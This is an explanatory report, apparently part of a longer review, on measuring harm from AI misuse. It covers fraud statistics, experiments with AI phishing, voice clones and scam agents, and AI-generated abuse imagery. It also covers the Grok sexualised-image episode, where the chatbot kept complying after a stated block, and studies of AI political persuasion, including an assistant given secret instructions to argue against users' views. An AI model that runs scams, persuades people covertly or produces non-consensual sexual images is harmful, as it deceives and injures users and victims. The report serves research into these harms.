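Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of that, or about 4%. The true share could be much higher, because many victims never learn whether a chatbot wrote the messages that fooled them. But criminals would have stolen some of the $893 million without AI, so the 4% doesn't measure how much harm AI caused.

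People often confuse three measures of AI crime: harm from crimes that involved AI, counterfactual harm (harm that would not have happened without AI), and harm traceable to one developer's model. Suppose a gang uses chatbots to steal $10 million and would have stolen $8 million without them. The crimes involving AI caused $10 million of harm, but the counterfactual harm is $2 million. If the gang used one company's model on half of its victims, about $5 million is traceable to that model. Yet the gang could have stolen almost as much without that model if it could easily have switched to a rival's.

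### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints from victims in 2025, and the losses were 26% higher than in 2024. The total excludes people who didn't complain and may count some people who complained more than once twice.

The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, put reported fraud losses for 2025 at about $16 billion, up about 25%. The FTC's database includes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies and companies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The same loss can appear in both the FBI's and the FTC's figures, so adding them would count some money twice.

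In Britain, banks report the fraud figures. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body, counted £1.28 billion in losses across 4.06 million cases in 2025. Each case is a defrauded card or account, so one victim can have several cases. The total includes money that banks later recovered but leaves out failed attempts.

A household survey can find fraud that victims never reported. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 4.2 million incidents of fraud in the year to March 2025. About 3 million involved a loss, and the victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those.

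None of these totals measures AI's role. The FBI first used a separate label for that in its 2025 figures. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, also counts reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. These rose from 193 in the year to March 2025 to 956 in the year to March 2026, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

### What victims know about AI

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, which can cause errors in both directions. A complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" might get the label even if the scammers used no AI. If someone spent months writing to a chatbot that posed as a girlfriend, their complaint would not get the label unless they suspected it was a chatbot.

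The FBI believes it is missing many cases of fraud involving AI. Victims reported losing more than $8 billion to investment scams, of which $632 million was lost to scams involving AI, and the bureau took this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That may well be true, but the gap could also exist because most investment scammers were not using AI.

The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of this difference arises because investment scams, which cause large losses, make up a large share of the AI complaints. The table compares average losses within four kinds of crime, calculated from the FBI's totals.

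| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Average loss in those | Average loss in all complaints of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Tech support scams | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Cases involving AI had higher average losses, but there were only 135, so a few large thefts could explain the difference. In romance and tech support scams, victims who mentioned AI lost less on average than other victims. These averages don't show that AI generally increases the loss per theft.

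The British police figures are even more sensitive to single cases. A fraud assessment by the National Assessment Centre (2026), part of Britain's National Crime Agency, cites a case from early 2024 in which criminals used deepfakes of a company's employees in a video meeting to trick a finance worker into transferring £20 million. That is more than twice the total losses in the police's 956 AI reports.

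The fivefold rise in those reports may also partly reflect growing awareness that a celebrity's face in an advertisement can be fake. The Centre concluded that criminals are using generative AI to improve existing kinds of fraud rather than to invent new ones. In 2026, Europol similarly described the use of AI to tailor scams and automate fraud, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*.

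### Did fraud grow faster after ChatGPT?

Fraud losses reported to the FBI grew at a faster percentage rate before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 than after. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, about two and a half times as much in two years, then took three years to double, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. If chatbots had caused most of the recent growth in fraud, that rate should have gone up after ChatGPT's release.

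This comparison is crude, because the pandemic pushed more of people's lives online after 2020 and losses might have levelled off after 2022 without AI. But a rising total is not by itself evidence of AI's effect, since the total was rising even faster before criminals had good chatbots.

Criminals in Britain and the United States had access to the same models in 2025, yet British losses rose only 4%. UK Finance also found that losses from impersonation scams and CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a company's boss, fell to record lows. A cloned voice seems most useful for these crimes. Purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls to fraud prevention by banks and better-informed customers, so AI could have made impersonation easier while other changes made it less profitable.

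### Experiments on phishing and cloned voices

Experiments can measure counterfactual harm more directly, because researchers can compare AI with the methods it would replace. Heiding and colleagues did this for phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email:

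| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Personalised, written by human experts | 54% |
| Personalised, researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Personalised, by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for information about each person and used it to write the email. Its emails did far better than the generic message but no better than the experts' emails. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a small difference between the three personalised versions.

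The main saving is therefore in labour. A criminal who can already afford experts gains little from AI on each email, but one who sends generic messages to a million people could now personalise them all. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when aimed at a large enough audience. This estimate comes from an economic model, and a click in an experiment does not show that a real scam would have succeeded in taking money.

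Other volunteers have been much harder to fool. In 2025, Reuters and Heiding sent emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older Americans, and about 11% clicked. The test shows that chatbot-written emails can work, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they work better than emails scammers write themselves.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people and tested whether listeners could tell the clones from the real voices. When listeners heard a real voice and its clone, they thought both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as AI about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

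The listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas a parent might notice something odd in a child's voice. But the listeners were also paying close attention and had no reason to panic. Fraud reports suggest that losses from voice cloning are still fairly small. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which criminals can clone the voice of a relative who supposedly needs help.

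### Can a model run the whole conversation?

Romance and investment scams need many workers because they depend on weeks of messages. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to gangs in South-East Asia that use forced labour.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and found that 87% of the work consisted of structured conversations that a language model could take over. They then had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with human operators and with an AI agent, without telling them which was which. At the end, each partner asked for a small, harmless favour. The agent got 46% of the volunteers to comply, and the humans got 18%.

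These percentages represent ten and four people in a group of 22, and the favour did not involve their savings. The volunteers also rated the agent as more trustworthy. The study is the strongest experimental evidence that AI could make each scam more likely to succeed as well as cheaper to run, though a professional scammer might have done better than the study's operators.

Gressel and colleagues also ran the conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them, since each message looked harmless.

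To run a phone scam, a model must be able to speak and operate a website at the same time. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang built agents that tried to obtain passwords or move money out of accounts. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts overall, at an average cost of 75 cents per successful scam. The researchers played the victims and complied with the requests, so the result shows that an agent could complete the steps in 2024 but not that it could convince anyone.

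### Scams that buy AI tools

Cryptocurrency payments leave public records, so it is possible to compare real scams that paid AI vendors with those that didn't. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee, reports that scams that had paid Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams with no such payments. Scams that paid these vendors also received about nine times as many transfers a day. The vendors sold face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Burns Koven works for Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells the results.

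The roughly 4.5-fold difference is much larger than any in the FBI's averages, but it is not an estimate of what AI adds. Chainalysis cannot detect AI use by scammers who buy AI tools with ordinary money or use a free chatbot, so they are in the comparison group. This would make the measured difference too small.

A bigger problem is probably that large gangs buy more tools of every kind, which would instead exaggerate AI's effect on scam income. Burns Koven also reported that scams using phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fake websites and messages, took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and that scams that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. A phishing kit cannot plausibly turn a $1,000 scam into a $688,000 one by itself. More likely, organised gangs buy kits and part-time scammers don't, and the same may be true of AI tools. A better test would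 compare the same gang's income before and after it first paid an AI vendor.

INTERPOL (2026) announced that fraud enhanced by AI is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The announcement gives no source or method, but Chainalysis reported the same multiple for revenue. If both figures come from the same data, INTERPOL's is not independent evidence, and it measures revenue rather than profit.

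### Estimates from advocates, vendors and consultants

The largest figures for AI fraud mostly come from scaling up smaller ones. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts American losses in 2025 at about seven times the FBI's total, to allow for victims who didn't file a complaint. It puts losses from AI fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. This assumes that victims of AI scams are as likely to complain as other victims, and it doesn't account for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved.

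Some fraud goes unreported, but nobody knows how much. Lois Greisman, an FTC official, has said that reported losses are just a fraction of actual ones, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Estimates of global fraud losses are no firmer. INTERPOL has cited a figure of $442 billion from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which campaigns against scams, but calls it only "one estimate", as Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* noted. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, put consumers' losses in 2025 at £430 billion in a foreword to the UK Finance report. The two estimates differ by more than $100 billion, or about five times the FBI's total.

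Companies that sell defences also have a reason to emphasise AI. In 2025 Microsoft, which sells security software, gave click rates of 54% for phishing automated by AI and 12% for standard phishing. Heiding and colleagues had found the same figures, but Microsoft left out their finding that phishing by human experts also reached 54%. Most of the difference came from personalising the email, but a reader of Microsoft's figures would conclude that AI makes phishing 4.5 times more effective.

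In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, an increase of about 34% a year. The FBI's total for 2025 is close to that path, but this doesn't confirm that AI contributed to the increase. Losses had grown faster than that before ChatGPT, so extending the old trend would have predicted at least as much fraud.

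### Sexual images of children

Money is a poor measure of some kinds of abuse. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of someone, and the images can be fake. The FBI received 11,316 sextortion reports from people under 20 in 2025, with total losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 per report. That figure doesn't measure the fear and shame these victims describe.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, counts images and videos instead. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. They placed about 65% of these videos in the most severe category under British law. Better searching cannot easily explain such a large increase, which coincided with a rapid improvement in video models. The count leaves out material that offenders keep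 on their own computers or share where analysts cannot reach it.

It is easier to show that AI added to the harm in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse than in fraud, because offenders could hardly have made most of these videos without a video model. Some videos show real children and were made from photographs of them or imagery of their past abuse. Many offenders run open-weight models on their own machines, which makes it harder to trace the videos to one developer.

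American figures are much larger, but the AI label on them can be misleading. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, which receives online companies' reports of abuse material. The center counted 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024, 485,000 in the first half of 2025, and more than a million by the end of that year.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material while checking data it had collected to train its models. These images were connected with AI because Amazon might have trained a model on them, not because a model had made them, so the total greatly overstates the number of AI-generated images.

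Surveys can also reach children who never report what happened. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. The figure is scaled up from children's own answers and doesn't show which tools people used.

### Three million images in eleven days

The clearest case of one product causing many small harms in a short time began at the end of December 2025. Users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to show her in a bikini or in even less clothing. Grok then posted the edited picture publicly, often where the woman and her followers could see it.

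The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 3 million of the 4.6 million Grok produced between December 29 and January 8 were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

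The estimates differ partly because the Center used a broader definition that also covered men and children. Neither is a count of victims, since one person could appear in many images. The Center also could not establish how many of the people were real or had agreed to the edit. Even if only one sexualised image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, the Center's figures would imply about 300,000 such images in less than two weeks.

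Some AI-generated images were clearly criminal. The Internet Watch Foundation said in January that its analysts had found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. X first responded by promising to remove illegal content and suspend the accounts of people who requested it. On January 9 it limited image generation by Grok on X to paying subscribers. On January 14 it said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot in private conversations and told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. In their first round of tests, Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests.

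Regulators began to act before X had finished changing the product. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same on January 11. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. California's attorney general opened one on January 14 and two days later ordered xAI to stop producing the images. On January 26 the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly to examine whether X had assessed the risks before it added Grok's new functions.

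All three quantities of harm are easier to estimate here than for fraud. Every image involved AI, and because Grok's own account posted them, researchers could trace them all to one developer. The counterfactual harm is less certain because "nudify" apps could already make such pictures, though people had to look for those apps and share the results themselves. The Times counted 1.8 million sexualised images, compared with only about 300,000 Grok images of any kind in the nine days before the surge. Most of the sexualised images therefore probably would not have appeared on X without the new feature.

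The episode also weakens the usual argument for dealing with diffuse misuse after release, because xAI could have found the problem without predicting what a hidden criminal network would do. A tester could have seen it within a minute by uploading a photograph of a colleague and asking for the person to be shown in a bikini.

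## How far does AI persuasion change votes and opinions?

In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions by 10 percentage points or more. Researchers have not found effects that large in ordinary chatbot use or in real elections. This difference limits what a developer can learn by testing a model's persuasiveness before release.

### Conversations about politics

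*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group, more than some larger models did. In one of the experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month later.

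The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many checkable claims it made. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring messages to the recipient. It found no clear advantage from conversation either, but in the much larger British experiments conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

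The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed with its position. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so a ban on false claims would still leave a propagandist with plenty of effective arguments.

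The researchers also made a small open-weight model more persuasive by adding a second model that chose the best of several replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an older version of GPT-4o. Developers of open-weight models like this one cannot ban people who misuse them.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations took place about two months before the 2024 US presidential election. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of candidate support, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar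 conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

Changes in how Americans said they would vote were smaller. After the conversations, the share of participants who planned to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points in the pro-Harris group, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect on support for the candidates lasted a month. They put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

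Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

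The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat about something other than politics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
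| AI without those limits | About 13.9 points |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

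In a separate experiment, the AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either the AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21 pence. These donations were tiny, so the result doesn't show that the AI would be equally good at persuading people to give away their savings.

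When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign that wanted to change votes would therefore need to reach people shortly before an election or talk to them repeatedly. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

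### Eight weeks of hidden argument

People in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose what to discuss. The team built an AI assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 people used it for a month before the experiment began.

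For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version of the assistant. At the end, some of these people had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden arguments had a statistically significant effect, but only a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

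One reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers chose a subject related to jobs and money, then added economic news and suggested topics when too few people were seeing the arguments.

But the hidden arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. Velez and colleagues estimated it at about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open ones.

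Timing may explain some of the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of some hidden arguments had weeks to fade. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of seeing an argument was about two-fifths that of the open conversation. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly choose who had a recent opening.

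The group whose assistant had secret instructions rated it as more biased and was less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that made its assistant push harder would be easier to catch. They acknowledge that their instructions were restrained, and that a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

The result makes it harder to set a capability threshold for persuasion. The models behind the assistant were highly persuasive in open conversations, so a developer that ran only that kind of test would have expected a much larger effect than eight weeks of hidden argument produced. The experiment also simulates a company manipulating its own users. A propagandist using ChatGPT cannot change its instructions for other users and has to find an audience some other way.

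### From one conversation to an electorate

Political scientists often divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most research on AI persuasion forces people to receive the message, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. A real campaign has to pay for people's attention or earn it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter using chatbots, compared with about $100 using ordinary methods, but they thought ordinary methods were much easier to expand.

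Suppose a campaign in a state with 5 million voters gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot. If 5% of those 100,000 people switch to its candidate, and a third of the switches last until election day, the campaign gains about 1,700 votes. That would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where the official margin was 537 votes, but very few elections are that close. If the other side uses a chatbot too, some of the gains will cancel out.

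Getting even 2% of voters to have such a conversation may be difficult. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People mostly asked factual questions, such as when the election was. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

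*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. But earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Political fakes in 2024 and 2025

Observers can count the AI fakes in a real election, but they can't rerun it without the fakes to see whether people would have voted differently. Most counts for 2024 were lower than people had feared. Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 27 viral pieces of AI content across that year's British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections. Neither count includes fakes that nobody recognised as AI-generated.

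Most of the US political deepfakes in one 2024 collection were satire, according to Poynter (2024). Fakes that spread widely tended to support stories people were already telling. For example, PolitiFact reported that AI images of animal abuse spread widely online after Trump and his running mate falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. The images may have helped the rumour spread, but the candidates had already given it a huge audience.

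A cloned voice can interfere with an election without changing anyone's opinion. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million. A jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily, and nobody established how many people stayed home because of the call.

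In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated video news report showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing that she had withdrawn. Meta removed the video, and Connolly won with 63% of the vote. The video was unlikely to change the result because her lead was so large, but the same fake could have mattered more in a close race.

American campaigns also used AI openly in 2025. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid, a candidate for lieutenant governor in Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent after she refused to debate him. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign briefly posted a deepfake ad about his opponent. Both candidates lost, but that does not show how using AI affected their vote totals.

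### Romania's annulled election

The most serious court action came in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election two days before the runoff. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom polls had given little chance, had won the first round in November with about 23% of the vote. In its December 6 ruling, the court cited undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

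The evidence of coordination was stronger than the evidence of AI use. Intelligence documents that the president declassified described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu. People can run thousands of fake accounts and pay influencers without a language model, and the documents did not show that AI had made the decisive posts. They also did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

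It was also unclear who had paid for all of the promotion. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's. That campaign seemed to have ended up helping him. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence.

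Romanian authorities barred Georgescu and reran the election in May 2025. George Simion, another nationalist, won 41% in the first round but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Simion's result suggests that many voters already wanted a nationalist, so the TikTok campaign may have directed existing support towards Georgescu instead of creating it. The annulment is evidence that covert online campaigns can have severe political consequences, but weak evidence about what AI adds to them.

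### The US midterms of 2026

AI became much more common in American political advertising in 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign ads, had found 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with total spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October the count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

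According to the project, these figures are too low because AI use is hard to detect. But they measure only how widely campaigns adopted AI, not how much influence it gave them.

According to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026), most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democrats in invented scenes. In Georgia, Republican congressman Mike Collins's campaign made a video in which Democratic senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say he had only seen a farm on Instagram (The Express Tribune, 2026). In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In one, he seemed to call Jesus "a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact.

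*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. He won, and Republicans did badly overall. These results make it unlikely that AI ads gave the campaigns that used them a large advantage. They don't rule out a small one, because Talarico might have won by more without the ads. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would need something like a group of similar districts where the ads did not run.

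AI companies' safeguards were still uneven just before the US midterms. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August, with follow-up tests in October. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about the election, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some also created fake election images on request.

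### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI were exaggerated. They said the internet already contained more false stories than anyone could read, and a small group of people who sought them out accounted for most of the readership. More stories would not give that group more time to read or interest everyone else. They also doubted that more realistic or personalised fakes would make much difference, since crude ones already worked on people who wanted to believe them.

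Later experiments support their doubts about personalisation. Their argument about supply is less convincing for chatbots, because a conversation with one can change the mind of someone who disagrees. Simon accepts that AI can persuade people but still thinks it is far from deciding elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he considers a steady loss of trust in institutions the greater danger.

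Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion by examining individual fakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found that half were not meant to deceive. People could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for instance by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. This is good evidence that AI added little to those fakes. But the collection consisted of known examples, so it is weaker evidence about undetected networks of fake people.

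Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and 20 other researchers warned about such networks in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a large group of AI personas that one operator controls. Each persona has a stable identity and remembers earlier conversations. Together, the personas can test different messages and adapt to what works, while varying their wording to be harder to detect.

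The main danger they describe is that a view can appear to be widely shared. Someone might ignore one stranger's argument about immigration but change their mind if dozens of people in a local online group seem to agree with it. The signatories of the warning include David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and Christopher Summerfield, who all worked on the chatbot experiments.

A swarm could partly solve the problem of reaching people, because it would join conversations they were already having. But most replies on social media are short, closer to the brief mentions that had little effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment than to a 14-minute discussion. The warning therefore depends on whether many short messages from apparently different people can be as persuasive as one long conversation. Velez and colleagues did not test this, because all their messages came from one assistant.

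The closest real-world test was an unauthorised experiment by University of Zurich researchers, which became public in April 2025. They used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without telling its users. A draft paper reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but the researchers decided not to publish it after an outcry. The experiment suggests that AI personas can pass as people for months, but it is a poor guide to most of social media because people go to ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, and the accounts did not work together as a swarm.

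To change the sceptics' minds, researchers would need to show that AI causes more people to see and believe false claims, ideally in a randomised experiment on people's ordinary social media feeds. Showing that there are more deepfakes would not be enough, since the sceptics already expect AI to increase the supply of misinformation.

The warning about swarms would be weaker if independent researchers searched complete platform data during several elections and found few coordinated personas, or found that the personas had little effect on people's views. Failing to find swarms without that data would be less convincing evidence, because a good swarm would look like ordinary users. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring and an international observatory to collect such evidence.

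Social media companies hold most of the data that would help settle the dispute, and some have made it harder to get. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram.

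## Can many small misuses add up to a catastrophe?

Small misuses can add up in three ways. Their combined losses can be very large. They can share a cause, such as one model or one criminal method, so that many succeed at once. Or they can weaken an institution, such as a bank or an election authority, until it fails. Losses already total billions of dollars by some ways of counting fraud, and a shared cause has produced at least one sudden surge of abuse, on X in January 2026. Nobody has yet documented an institution that failed because of AI misuse.

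### The plain sum

The total harm is the number of harmful acts multiplied by the average loss. If 100,000 people misuse a model in a year and each does $20,000 of harm, the total is $2 billion. That is twice California's threshold, but the threshold applies to a single incident, so these losses couldn't be added together to meet it.

If 100,000 people each steal $20,000 with the model's help but would have stolen $16,000 without it, the model's counterfactual harm is $4,000 per person, or $400 million in total. This sum grows only in proportion to the number of acts, so at that rate it would take 50 million misusers to reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

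A loss of $2 billion can be worse for the victims when it comes from 100,000 thefts than when it comes from one. A large company can pass a loss on to its insurers and shareholders, while a retired person who loses $20,000 may never replace it. The number of victims can also differ from the number of events, since one cyberattack can take money from a million people. The single-incident test depends on the number of events, which makes little difference to anyone who has lost their savings.

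Speed matters more, because hospitals that can treat 50 extra patients a day can deal with 5,000 over 100 days, but many of those patients would die if they all arrived on the same morning. A sudden disaster can therefore do more harm than the same injuries spread over a year. It is reasonable to give sudden disasters extra weight, but that doesn't justify ignoring harm that builds up slowly. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, nearly all in crashes far too small to meet California's threshold, and governments still require cars to meet safety standards before they go on sale.

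### Many losses with one cause

The average loss isn't enough to estimate how much worse than normal a bad year could be, because that depends on whether the losses tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose there are N losses. Each has a variance of s², which measures how widely the loss can vary around its average. Every pair of losses has a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they move together exactly. The variance of the sum contains N terms of s², one for each loss, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

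s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

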